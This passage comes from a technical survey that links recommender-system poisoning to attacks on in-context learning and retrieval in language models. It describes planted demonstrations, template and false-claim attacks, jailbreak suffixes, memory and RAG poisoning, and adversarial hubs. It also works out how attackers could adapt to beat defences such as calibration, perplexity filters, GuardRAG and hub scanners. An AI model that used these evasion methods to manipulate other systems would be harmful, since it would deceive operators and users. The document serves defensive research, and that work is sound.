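| Sentiment | 95.3 | 19.6 | 95.3 | 87.9 |
| Toxic comments | 69.2 | 8.0 | 88.4 | 82.2 |
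| Illicit promotion | 78.9 | 60.2 | 95.7 | 74.8 |

After the template attack, the Llama classifier with 32 demonstrations caught none of the target texts in any task. He and colleagues describe the false-claim results on the two models as generally consistent, but the figures for sentiment and toxic comments differ widely between the models. Only the template attack transferred well to the larger model. He and colleagues also found the best settings by testing many of them on the Llama classifiers, which the attacker they assume could not do. For illicit promotion, imitating some layouts defeated the classifier completely, while imitating another removed only 18% of its detections.

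In these models a token can attend only to earlier ones, so the input, which comes last, can't change any demonstration's key. The false claim must work through the query or through the model's reading of the claim itself. Matching can explain part of the effect, because a sentence that calls the text "positive" might move the query towards the positive demonstrations, and the claim worked better at the end of the input than at the beginning. He and colleagues did not measure attention, so the cause is still unknown.

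Two-tower retrieval does not explain the template attack. A two-tower model encodes items and requests separately, so an item can't be mistaken for the request. A language model gets everything as one stream of text and has to infer where the demonstrations end and the input begins.

### In-context learning as training

Another theory holds that a model behaves as if it had briefly trained on its demonstrations by gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Recommendation Behaviors of In-Context Learning LLMs Through Gradient Descent*, developed it for recommenders that place examples of a user's behaviour in the prompt. Their LRGD model writes the output of an attention head as

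output = W₀ φ(**q**) + c Σᵢ **v**ᵢ (φ(**k**ᵢ) · φ(**q**))

Here W₀ comes from the instructions, the sum covers the demonstration tokens, c normalises the weights, and φ is a mapping chosen so that φ(**k**) · φ(**q**) approximates exp(**k** · **q**). The sum has the form of one gradient step in which each token is a training pair, with its key as the input and its value as the target.

It is also ordinary attention, so for a single head, LRGD predicts the same attacks as the two-tower account. For deeper networks, Xu and colleagues assume that the effect of the activation functions is constant for a given prompt. An attacker changes the prompt, so this assumption limits what LRGD can predict about attacks.

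Theories based on regression predict that a planted example can steer the output even when it matches the input poorly. Suppose eight clean examples have x = 1 and y = 1, and the model fits a line through the origin. The slope is Σxy/Σx² = 1, so the model predicts 1 for a new input of x = 1. Adding one planted example at x = −4 with y = 4 changes the slope to (8 − 16)/(8 + 16), or about −0.33, and the prediction changes sign. Softmax attention with scores equal to the product of the two x values would give the planted example less than 0.1% of the weight, because its x value and the input's have opposite signs. An attacker who trusted the regression account would therefore plant extreme examples rather than the close ones that matching favors.

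Gao and Gao found no step resembling a gradient update in the models they examined. In their tests, demonstrations also failed to teach classes that the model didn't already represent in a simple form, such as those defined by a word's third letter. Adding more demonstrations didn't help, and planted ones would probably fail too. They tested only two-class sentence labelling, so regression may still describe numerical tasks.

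Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, start from the regression account and bound the damage an attacker can do. For a simplified transformer with linear attention, they proved that

worst-case error ≤ normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + O(1/N)

where ρ is how far the attacker shifts the distribution of tasks, d is the number of input dimensions, m is the dimension of each attention head and N is the number of demonstrations. The tolerable shift grows with √m, and the extra demonstrations needed grow at least with ρ². But the first penalty doesn't contain N, so in this bound more demonstrations can't remove it.

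Zhang and colleagues also flipped labels in prompts for 21 real models of up to 7 billion parameters and recorded the largest flipped fraction at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight demonstrations, that fraction was 0.44 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.51 for one with 1.5 billion. When half the labels are wrong, matching cannot identify the correct label, so this robustness probably comes from the meaning of the labels. The exact values are doubtful because the paper reports fractions as high as 0.60, although at most half of the labels were flipped.

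*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a separate bound for attacks on the input. In a simple two-cluster problem with d dimensions, robust prediction needs a number of demonstrations proportional to √d, while ordinary prediction needs one. With 10,000 dimensions, robust prediction needs 100 times a constant. The theorem covers only small numerical changes to the input, not attacks that imitate the prompt's layout.

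### In-context learning as inference

The Bayesian account treats demonstrations as evidence about which task the model faces. The model starts with a prior belief about likely tasks and updates it with each example. Say it considers ordinary labels 10,000 times as likely as swapped ones, and expects 10% of labels to be errors under either task. Each swapped example then favours the swapped task by 9 to 1. With m swapped and n clean examples,

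log-odds of the swapped task = −9.21 + 2.20 (m − n)

so the attacker needs five more swapped examples than clean ones. This is a volume attack, but the number depends on how strange the target task is, and similarity to the input doesn't matter. The best planted examples would agree with one another and point clearly to one alternative task. The account also fits the finding that varied harmful examples make better jailbreaks than examples of a single kind, because variety is evidence for a general rule.

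*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) supports this view. Its belief-updating model predicted how strongly a language model adopted swapped sentiment labels, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. Swapping labels took many more examples than changing the language model's persona, as one would expect if swapped labels have a lower prior.

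The Bayesian account explains the effect of the single corrupted demonstration studied by Jiao and colleagues as poorly as label share does, since seven correct examples should easily outweigh it. Liu also objects that varied nonsense labels should give a Bayesian learner no information about the task, yet when the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This objection is weaker, because the learner could reasonably conclude that the task is to answer with one of those words.

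### Feedback loops and contamination across users

Some recommender failures require time and more than one user. When a recommender trains on clicks from its own recommendations, an item with an early advantage can keep it, and fake profiles can affect people the attacker has never encountered. Neither problem occurs with a single prompt, because nothing in it carries over to the next one. A long conversation is a partial exception, because the model's earlier answers remain in view and can act as examples.

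Reusing stored outputs restores the feedback loop, even for a single user. In the recommender that Xu and colleagues built, a language model writes demonstrations for a user, and the system saves those that lead to correct recommendations. The model then draws on the saved demonstrations to write new ones. Over repeated rounds, the demonstrations grew more alike and the gains shrank. Borrowing a demonstration from a separately optimised series reduced the problem. For art supplies, the system scored 0.396 on a standard ranking measure with three such series, up from 0.378 with one.

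Contamination across users also requires a shared store, as in the memory attack by Dong and colleagues. Whether planted material spreads depends on how often the agent copies it. If an agent uses each planted record in ten later tasks and saves a similar record after two of them, each record produces two more and their number grows. If it instead saves one after every twentieth use, each record produces half a new record on average and the copying eventually stops. Giving each user a separate memory would confine the copies to one person's store but would not stop them from accumulating there.

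## Defences that correct the similarity score

An operator can respond to an attack on a similarity score by correcting the score. Recommender engineers already adjust scores that favour an item because it is popular, has a long vector or lies close to every query, and several of their corrections have counterparts in language models. Nearly all of these corrections address accidental biases, whereas an attacker can study a correction and work around it. Some corrections need only a model's output probabilities, others need its weights, and those that protect a demonstration store need the retriever's vectors.

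### Subtracting item frequency

When a two-tower model draws its negatives from the training batch, popular items serve as negatives more often, and training pushes their scores down too far. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*, corrected this in a YouTube system that searches tens of millions of videos. During training, the corrected score is

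s(u, d) − log Q(d)

where s(u, d) is the score of user u with item d, and Q(d) is the probability that the item appears in a batch. The method estimates Q from the stream of training data, so it can handle new videos. According to Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, the correction is now standard practice at companies including Google, Pinterest, ByteDance and Kuaishou.

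The correction favours popular items, although its formula looks like a penalty on them. Suppose a user picks a hit song 1% of the time, as everyone else does, and a niche song 0.1% of the time, compared with 0.001% for people in general. Without the correction, an ideally trained model scores each song by the logarithm of the ratio of this user's rate to the general rate, which is 0 for the hit and 4.6 for the niche song. With the correction, it scores each song by the logarithm of this user's rate alone, which is −4.6 for the hit and −6.9 for the niche song, so the hit ranks first.

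Khrylchenko and colleagues tested the correction on more than 300 billion interactions from a music streaming service. The standard correction raised the share of the next day's listening that appeared among the model's top 1,000 candidates from 31.3% to 43.1%. Its derivation treats the item the user chose as a random draw, although that item is always present. A refined version removes the item from the loss's denominator and gives less weight to pairs the model already gets right. This raised the share to 46.2%. Among the top ten candidates, however, the share was 7.0% with the refined version, 7.6% with the standard correction and 6.8% with neither.

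The correction offers no protection against fake profiles, because it treats real and fake popularity the same way. It might even help an attacker who makes an item frequent, because it removes the extra penalty on frequent items. An operator also has to apply the correction during training, and a planted demonstration involves no training.

Khrylchenko and colleagues trace the correction to early language models, which sampled the vocabulary during training to save computation. Modern models use the whole vocabulary, so they have no such sampling error to correct.

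A closer counterpart subtracts the logarithm of frequency after training. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes this method, called logit adjustment, for classifiers that saw far more examples of some classes than of others:

adjusted score(y) = score(y) − log P_train(y)

By Bayes' rule, the adjusted score suits a test in which all classes are equally common. The same subtraction turns the −4.6 and −6.9 above into 0 and 4.6, which puts the niche song first again.

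### Calibrating on an empty input

Contextual calibration makes the same kind of adjustment to a few-shot prompt without knowing any frequencies. Zhao and colleagues keep the demonstrations, replace the input with a string that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label. Any preference at this point comes from the prompt or the model, so they divide it out:

corrected p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) / p(y | "N/A")

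With one negative and one positive film review as demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it then gives a real review 58%. Calibration divides each label's probability by that label's probability for "N/A", which gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "negative". Rescaled to sum to one, these give "positive" 46%, so the answer changes to "negative". In effect, calibration raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. This is equivalent to subtracting ln(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, from the log-odds of "positive" for every input, which is the form Guo and Yuan use.

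Zhao and colleagues averaged the result over three empty inputs and raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points. The method needs output probabilities but not weights. An operator who sees only text could estimate the probabilities by sampling many answers, although 100 samples would measure the 61.8% only to within about 10 points.

Each calibration is valid for only one prompt. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) makes a separate call with an empty input for every label order it tests. If a retriever picks new demonstrations for each input, every request needs at least one extra call. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* notes that estimating the bias separately for each query can take too much computation to be practical, but that ignoring how the bias varies between queries can hurt performance.

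Batch calibration avoids the artificial input by estimating the bias from the model's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled inputs, as *TriCalRAG* (2026) describes it. Guo and Yuan use it to find where the bias lies and do not consider it a deployable fix. An attacker could also exploit it by flooding a moderation system with toxic comments. If the average probability of "toxic" reached 80%, dividing each label's probability by its average and rescaling them to sum to 100% would lower a comment's probability of "toxic" from 70% to 37%, so the system would let it through.

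Calibration of either kind can only shift the balance between labels. Suppose demonstrations with swapped labels lead a model to give "positive" log-odds of −2 on good reviews and +2 on bad ones. Subtracting a constant shifts both figures by the same amount, so good reviews still score lower than bad ones. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) calls such a model substantially misoriented and proposes a fitted correction.

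### How calibration can help a planted example

The label-share model roughly predicts which attacks calibration would stop. The calculations below are inferred from the model, not measured, and assume that an empty input matches every ordinary demonstration equally well. Each figure is the attacker's label share, and the attack succeeds when that share exceeds 0.50.

| Attack | Real input | Empty input | After calibration |
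|---|---|---|---|
| Four planted examples scoring 0.5, two clean ones scoring 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| One planted example with an advantage of 1.0 over eight clean ones | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| One planted example with an advantage of 2.5 over eight clean ones | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| The same, with the advantage on every input, even an empty one | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Calibration completely cancels the volume attack in the first row, because the surplus of planted labels also affects the score for the empty input. It also cancels the hub's advantage in the last row, leaving a tie. The clean examples would win if they matched the real input even slightly better than they matched the empty one.

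But calibration helps a planted example that matches only the inputs it targets. The example's label is rare in the prompt, and calibration corrects for that rarity as if it were a bias. This lowers the advantage the example needs from above ln 8, or 2.08, to anything above zero, so the attack in the second row succeeds only with calibration. The problem is worst when the attacker's label is rare, and it mostly disappears if the clean examples are balanced between the two labels.

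An attacker who expects calibration would therefore choose the affinity route, and could test the planted example against the usual empty strings, since these are public. Zhao and colleagues designed calibration to correct accidental bias, and these calculations fully support only that use.

### Adjusting labels and positions inside the heads

Yu and Ananiadou corrected the same biases inside the model. For majority label bias, they strengthened the rarer label in the in-context heads. At each position with that label, they took the value-output vector multiplied by its attention weight, scaled it by

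a = 0.03 × (count of the commoner label / count of the rarer label)

and added the result to the model's final state. With four "bar" and two "foo" demonstrations, a is 0.06. This reduced the swing in accuracy after the removal of a random demonstration by 29.1% in Llama-7B (from about 14 percentage points to about 10) and 14.9% in GPT-J. On financial news, GPT-J's swing grew from 4 points to 6.

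This correction has the same weakness as calibration. One planted example among eight clean ones has the rarer label, so the formula would strengthen it (*a* = 0.24). The method doesn't distinguish a label that is rare by accident from one that an attacker has just introduced.

Their correction for recency bias, which removes the position term from the same heads, reduced the spread of accuracy across demonstration orders by only 23.4% in Llama and 10.6% in GPT-J. The spread of attention in those heads fell more, by 40.1% and 37.7%, so evening out attention only partly stabilised accuracy. The improvement also varied by task. In Llama, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 30 to 18 points on film reviews but from 42 to 39 on news topics.

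An attacker who can choose the order would therefore keep most of the advantage. The attacker also needs only one bad order, which may still exist when the average spread is smaller. Both interventions require the model's weights and a search for the relevant heads. Yu and Ananiadou did not test either intervention against an attacker.

### Removing vector length

Since a dot product rewards long vectors, a recommender can reduce the effect of length when it serves results. Kim, Park and Kim (2023), in *Test-Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation*, use the score

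cos(**u**, **v**) · ‖**v**‖^(1 − p)

where p sets the strength of the correction. At p = 0, the ranking is the same as with a dot product, and at p = 1 only direction counts. In the earlier example of two items, A, which points more closely towards the user, overtakes the longer B once p exceeds about 0.51.

The correlation between an item's popularity and the length of its vector ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 in the models that Kim and colleagues trained. With p = 1, the share of relevant items in the top 20 rose from 7.5% to 14.2% on location check-ins, from 0.9% to 4.9% on Yelp reviews and from 1.1% to 6.5% on films. These tests sampled items uniformly, so popular items were no more likely to be relevant than others. On ordinary traffic, where popular items are often what people want, the gain could be smaller or even negative. The method also worked less well on models trained with a different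 loss, which had turned the vectors of popular items towards those of users who didn't want them.

The correction requires only access to the stored item vectors, with no retraining. *Adap-τ* (2023) instead normalises vectors during training and also reports better recommendations. Atamaniuk compares raw and unit-length scoring to diagnose the effect of length, but does not recommend unit-length scoring as a remedy.

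In a demonstration retriever, normalising the embeddings would block attacks that depend on vector length. But Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack also succeeded against retrievers that use cosine similarity, because an attacker can optimise direction instead. The equivalent defence in an attention head would be to give every key vector the same length, which requires changing the model. This would probably achieve little, because key lengths vary only moderately and attention sinks work mainly through direction.

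### Penalising items close to many queries

Hubness correction deals with direction. An operator collects a bank of typical queries and measures how similar each stored item is to them. An item that matches one query well and the others poorly is probably relevant, while an item that matches all of them is probably a hub. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested a version called querybank normalisation, which replaces the similarity s(q, j) between query q and item j with

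exp(β · s(q, j)) / Σ_b exp(β · s(b, j))

The sum covers the bank queries b that are most similar to item j, and β sets the strength of the correction. In the calculation below, β is 10 and the bank has three queries. The value 0.31 is the average similarity of correct images in the experiments on hubs, 0.39 is the average for adversarial hubs, and 0.15 is invented.

| Item | Similarity to the new query | Similarity to each bank query | Corrected score |
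|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image | 0.31 | 0.15 | 1.65 |
| Hub aimed at all queries | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Hub aimed at this query's topic | 0.39 | 0.15 | 3.67 |

The correction moves the general hub from first place to last. But if the bank contains no queries on the targeted topic, a hub aimed at that topic looks like a highly relevant item. The actual method applies the correction only when the top result for the new query also ranks highly for some query in the bank. A narrow hub may not meet that condition, in which case its similarity is left uncorrected and it stays in first place.

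Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on the MS COCO captions, using hubs built without accounting for the defence. The table gives the share of targeted captions for which the hub ranked first or reached the top ten.

| Hub aimed at | First, no defence | First, with defence | Top ten, no defence | Top ten, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
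| Captions containing one word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| One cluster of similar captions | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |

The defence clearly succeeded against the indiscriminate hub. It raised the share of captions that returned a correct image first from 10.9% to 49.7%, slightly above the 48.4% without any attack. The top-ten figures matter more for a retriever that fetches eight demonstrations, because a planted example only has to enter the prompt. With a variant of the defence that runs over 100 times faster, the hub ranked first for only 3.3% of captions but reached the top ten for 45.2%.

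Hubs aimed at one concept kept nearly all their reach, even though nobody had adapted them to the defence. A larger bank might cover more concepts, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that it could need millions or billions of queries. The system would also have to recalculate its list of hubs whenever someone added an item. If it did so only periodically, a new hub would work until the next update.

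They left attacks that adapt to hubness correction for future work, but they did test an adaptive attack against a different defence, which alters the images, for example by compressing or blurring them. Without any attack, this defence lowered the share of correct first results by an average of 14.1%. A hub made with those alterations in mind still ranked first for 24.6% of captions.

Hubness correction divides an item's score by how well the item matches a bank of queries. Calibration does nearly the same thing, dividing a label's probability by its probability on an empty input, which serves as a bank of one query. Both therefore stop an example that matches everything but miss one with a narrow target. An operator with access to the model's weights could combine the two by dividing the attention each demonstration receives by the average attention it receives over a bank of typical inputs.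 This might expose a hub among the demonstrations, but it would probably also miss a narrow attack.

### Turning down the strongest attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues' work on jailbreak suffixes provides the correction closest to the attention scores. They took all the contributions that attention carries from the user's text to the template tokens and reduced the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. The method requires access to the model's weights but no retraining, and it doesn't need to know which part of the text is the suffix.

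They tested it on about 1,500 jailbreak prompts for each of three models. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

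The loss of ability was at most 2.2 percentage points. These results are strong, but nobody had adapted the attack to the defence. An attacker who knew about the 1% cut-off could try to spread a suffix's influence over many tokens with moderate weights. Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that attackers can optimise attention directly. When they rewarded high attention during the search for suffixes, the average share of instructions on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1. A similar search could instead try to keep each weight below the cut-off, although this might weaken the attack.

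In the label-share model, multiplying a demonstration's weight by 0.1 subtracts ln 10, or 2.30, from its score. A single planted example would then need a score advantage above 4.38, instead of 2.08, to outweigh eight clean ones. But the same rule can also suppress a clean example that matches the input well. In the film-review prompt at the start, demonstration A had the right label and 0.64 of the attention. Multiplying its weight by 0.1 changes the head's output from about +0.35 to −0.23, which changes the answer from "positive" to "negative". The damage would probably be smaller in a real model, which spreads its attention over many heads and tokens, but Ben-Tov and colleagues did not measure how suppression affects learning from demonstrations.

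## Defences that detect, outvote or limit planted data

Score corrections leave planted examples in place and try to reduce their effect. An operator can instead remove suspicious examples, arrange the rest so that a few bad ones can't determine the answer, or restrict who may add them. Recommender security has versions of all three approaches, but many of these defences rely on comparing thousands of users.

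### Fake profiles that resemble each other

A shilling detector looks for user profiles that an attacker probably created. Many detectors use statistics about each profile. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes one that looks for accounts interacting with ordinary items but clicking unusually often on very popular ones, the pattern a bandwagon attack would leave. Another divides each item's ratings into fixed time intervals and looks for groups of users who rated it in the same interval.

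A supervised detector learns from labelled examples, but real datasets rarely record which profiles are fake. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) notes that researchers usually treat all existing profiles as genuine and add their own fakes for training. The detector may then miss attacks its makers didn't think of.

Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Mehta and Nejdl (2009) used it in PCA-VarSelect, a detector that works from the covariance between users, a measure of how closely their ratings move together. Fake profiles tend to move together because an attacker makes them in bulk. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) turns this into a rule that flags a profile if its correlation is above a set level with more than a set number of other profiles.

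Suppose a rule flags any profile that has a correlation of 0.9 or more with at least ten others. It would catch an attack of 25 near-copies, because each has 24 close matches, but miss an attack of eight, because each has only seven. Requiring fewer matches would catch the smaller attack but would also flag genuine users with common tastes. *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm* (2019) and *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) report that other detectors have the same difficulty with small attacks.

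An attacker can also give the filler items different ratings in each profile. This takes more effort, but *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) reports that principal-component methods can't reliably detect attacks whose profiles are not highly correlated.

### Eight examples and a large store

A detector that flags examples for resembling each other has far fewer pairs to compare in a prompt than in a recommender system. The film data that Lam and Riedl attacked had 7,463 users, or almost 28 million pairs, while a prompt with eight demonstrations has 28. A single planted example has no near-copy in the prompt, and the genuine examples may resemble each other more than any of them resembles the planted one, especially if a retriever chose them for their closeness to the input. The detector would then flag the genuine examples instead.

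In a short prompt, the operator can still check whether an example's text is strange, whether its label fits the text, and how much the answer changes when the example is removed. The label check works for a positive review marked "negative", but not for invented labels such as "foo", because nothing outside the prompt determines which label is right.

In a large demonstration store, the operator can again look for signs that records were planted as a group, such as near-duplicates, bursts of new records, accounts that contribute unusually many records, and records that match too many requests. Small attacks could still escape these checks. AgentPoison needed to poison less than 0.1% of its store, which may be too few records to form a visible group.

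### Fluent text and perplexity filters

A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Strings of unrelated words usually have much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, used GPT-2 to measure this on documents planted for a question-answering system. Honest documents had a perplexity of 143. The first two attacks in the table add words chosen by an automated search, the third adds the user's question, and the fourth rewrites the document in fluent language.

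| Retriever attacked | Added words | Added words, spread out | Added question | Fluent rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 989 | 1,827 | 119 | 74 |
| ANCE | 5,726 | 12,021 | 119 | 74 |
| Multilingual E5 | 113 | 392 | 119 | 74 |
| GTE Large | 224 | 447 | 119 | 74 |

The filter would catch most of the searched-for words, but the fluent attacks look more normal than honest text. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants passages written by a language model. Detecting these passages by perplexity gave an AUC of 0.25 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Removing exact duplicates didn't help either, because the model had written each passage separately.

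Perplexity is also a poor way to detect the suffixes that Zhou and colleagues added to demonstrations, because the suffixes raised it only slightly. They tested Onion, a filter that deletes out-of-place words. It restored 73% and 78% of the accuracy that Vicuna-7b had lost on negative reviews in the two film-review datasets, at most 37% of the loss for OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-13b, and none for LLaMA3.1-8b.

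Filters that look for commands hidden in text have a similar problem. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), a filter called DataFilter substantially reduced the success of attacks prepared in advance but lost most of that protection when attackers adapted to it.

### Scanning a store for hubs

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, released by Cisco, that searches a store for hubs. The scanner runs 10,000 sample queries, half of them random stored items and half the centres of clusters, and counts how often each item appears in the top 20, giving more weight to higher positions. It then measures how far each count is from the median, in units of the typical distance from the median. The mean and standard deviation would be less reliable because a hub inflates both. The scanner also checks whether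 an item's matches come from many unrelated topics.

Habler and colleagues used the method of Zhang, Suya and colleagues to plant ten hubs in each of two image collections with about 5,000 items. An operator who inspected the ten highest-scoring items would have found nine of the hubs, and one who inspected the top twenty would have found all ten.

Hubs aimed at one topic were harder to find. When ten of them were mixed with 15 harmless hubs that matched every topic, none of the ten were among the ten highest scores. Scanning with queries from only the targeted topic found all ten. Such a scan addresses the main weakness of hubness correction, which misses narrow hubs, but the operator has to scan the right topic.

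The scanner works best when planted items are rare. Its main measure separated them perfectly in five collections when they made up at most 2% of the items. At 10%, the average AUC fell to 0.92, with 0.76 on a collection of computer code. One planted example among eight is 12.5% of a prompt, so the method suits stores much better than prompts.

Habler and colleagues scanned a million ordinary web passages to estimate false alarms. The top 0.1% scored above 5, while planted hubs had scored 13 to 17. But those hubs were scored in the small collections, so the gap could differ in a store of a million items. They left the study of attackers who adapt to the scanner for future work. Such an attacker could make a hub that matches fewer queries and stays below the alert threshold, in which case the scanner would limit the hub's reach without detecting it.

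### Filters between the retriever and the model

A post-retrieval filter examines the items that a retriever has selected before the language model reads them. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, look for groups of passages that are unusually alike, much as a shilling detector looks for similar profiles. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and clusters the rest. It scores every cluster of at least three passages by

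suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) / spread

where relevance is the cosine similarity between the query and the cluster's centre, and spread is the average distance of the passages from that centre. GuardRAG then deletes the cluster with the highest score. Four passages with a relevance of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2 score 6.4, while three with the same relevance and a spread of 0.4 score 2.8.

GuardRAG removes the most suspicious cluster even if all its passages are legitimate. When Jiao, Wei and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, the filter deleted 36% of the legitimate material and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. This could be a serious problem for demonstrations, because a good retriever returns several close matches with the same label, and these would form the kind of cluster that GuardRAG deletes. A single planted example would escape the filter,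 which ignores groups of fewer than three.

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that doesn't need a group. The model answers once with all the retrieved passages, then again with each passage left out in turn. The filter removes the passage whose absence most changes the answer or reduces the model's uncertainty. With five passages, this takes six answers before the final one. The same test would suit a prompt with eight demonstrations.

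But Kumar and colleagues note that removing examples one at a time fails when several planted items support each other. In the label-share model, one planted example with a score advantage of 2.5 over each of eight clean ones has a share of 0.60, and removing it changes the answer. Two such examples have a combined share of 0.75. Removing either one leaves the other with 0.60, so the answer stays the same and neither looks suspicious.

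The table compares results on fixed attacks with results on attacks that adapted to the filter. The GuardRAG figures are for Llama-2-13B on the HotpotQA question set, and the others are for Natural Questions.

| Defence | Success of fixed attack, without → with defence | Success of adapted attack, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| GuardRAG | 77% → 6% | 77% → 23% |
| TriShieldRAG | 79% → 1% | 56% → 62% |
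| Leave-one-out filter in RAGuard | 10.1% → 0% | Not tested |

In the adapted attack on GuardRAG, the attacker wrote 15 passages per question and used feedback from the filter to pick the five that clustered least. Accuracy under this attack was only 64%. Jiao, Wei and colleagues also split five planted passages into groups of three and two with different content, and GuardRAG still removed 99% of the planted passages. Because GuardRAG deletes only one cluster, the two groups must nearly always have landed in the same one, so this was a weak test of the filter.

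TriShieldRAG has three layers: a check on each document, a ranking by trustworthiness and a vote among three language models. The adapted attack kept the original attack's false text but left out the copied question and added a plausible title. All 500 documents passed the first layer, and the other two layers didn't make up for it. The vote failed because all three models read the same retrieved passages. When nearly all the passages were false, the models agreed 96% of the time, almost always on the attacker's answer.

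### Clean examples as a counterweight

An operator who can't identify the altered demonstrations in a prompt can add clean ones. Zhou and colleagues added a few clean examples to prompts in which the attacker had altered all four demonstrations. They tested four models on two film-review datasets and measured how much of the lost accuracy on negative reviews this restored. The clean examples recovered 40% to 86% of it when placed before the altered ones, and 0% to 63% when placed after them, next to the input. Placing the clean examples first worked better in seven of the eight tests.

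The defences ranked in the opposite order against jailbreaks. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse when the attack used the same kind of optimised suffixes.

| Model | Altered examples | No defence | Clean examples before | Clean examples after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 2 | 76.1% | 57.9% | 4.4% |
| Vicuna-7b | 4 | 97.2% | 86.0% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 90.5% | 28.0% | 4.9% |
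| Mistral-7B | 4 | 98.9% | 93.6% | 8.6% |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 2 | 28.6% | 10.7% | 4.1% |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 4 | 62.0% | 66.4% | 9.3% |

Recency bias could explain the jailbreak results, where clean examples work best next to the request, but it can't explain the film-review results. Those may arise because a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so only clean examples at the start can change how the model represents the altered ones. Zhou and colleagues did not test either explanation, and an operator can't assume that one position is always best.

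The label-share model predicts that adding clean examples works better against volume than against affinity. When scores are equal, each clean example cancels one planted example. But a planted example with a score advantage of 4 counts as much as e⁴, or about 55, clean ones. An operator with eight clean examples would have to add 47 more to match it.

The jailbreak experiments allow a rough test, because Zhou and colleagues also used plain harmful examples without suffixes, which is closer to a volume attack. On Vicuna-7b, placing clean examples first cut the success of the plain attack by 62% with two harmful examples and 51% with four, but cut that of the optimised attack by only 24% and 12%, as the model predicts. On Mistral-7B with two harmful examples, the plain attack's success fell by 38% and the optimised attack's by 69%, which is the opposite pattern. With four, the success of both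 attacks fell by about 5%. The prediction therefore has little support so far. Even the Vicuna comparison is uncertain, because the optimised attack's success rate started much closer to 100%.

### Splitting the examples and taking a vote

Partition-and-vote defences limit the damage from a planted example without having to find it. The operator divides the examples into separate parts, gets an answer from each part alone, and returns the most common answer. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces this idea to Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides a training set and trains one classifier on each part.

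With five parts, one planted item can enter only one part and change only one vote. The table shows the worst case for a task with two labels.

| Vote without planted items | One planted item | Two planted items, in different parts |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4–1, same answer | 3–2, same answer |
| 4–1 | 3–2, same answer | 2–3, answer changes |
| 3–2 | 2–3, answer changes | 1–4, answer changes |

Each planted item can take one vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore certain to survive m planted items if

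votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > 2m

The answer is guaranteed to stay the same, but not to be correct. This guarantee holds however closely the planted example matches the input. In an ordinary prompt, one example with an advantage above ln n can outweigh n clean ones, but here it can dominate only its own part. An attacker has to control three of the five parts, so a close match to the input is no longer enough on its own.

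The planted item must not move honest items between parts. If the operator assigns examples to parts in order, inserting one at the start shifts all the others and can change every vote. Assigning each example by a fixed function of its own text avoids this. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) analyses attackers who can reorder the data separately from those who can't. It also defines a vote that returns a fixed fallback output when no answer has a strict majority.

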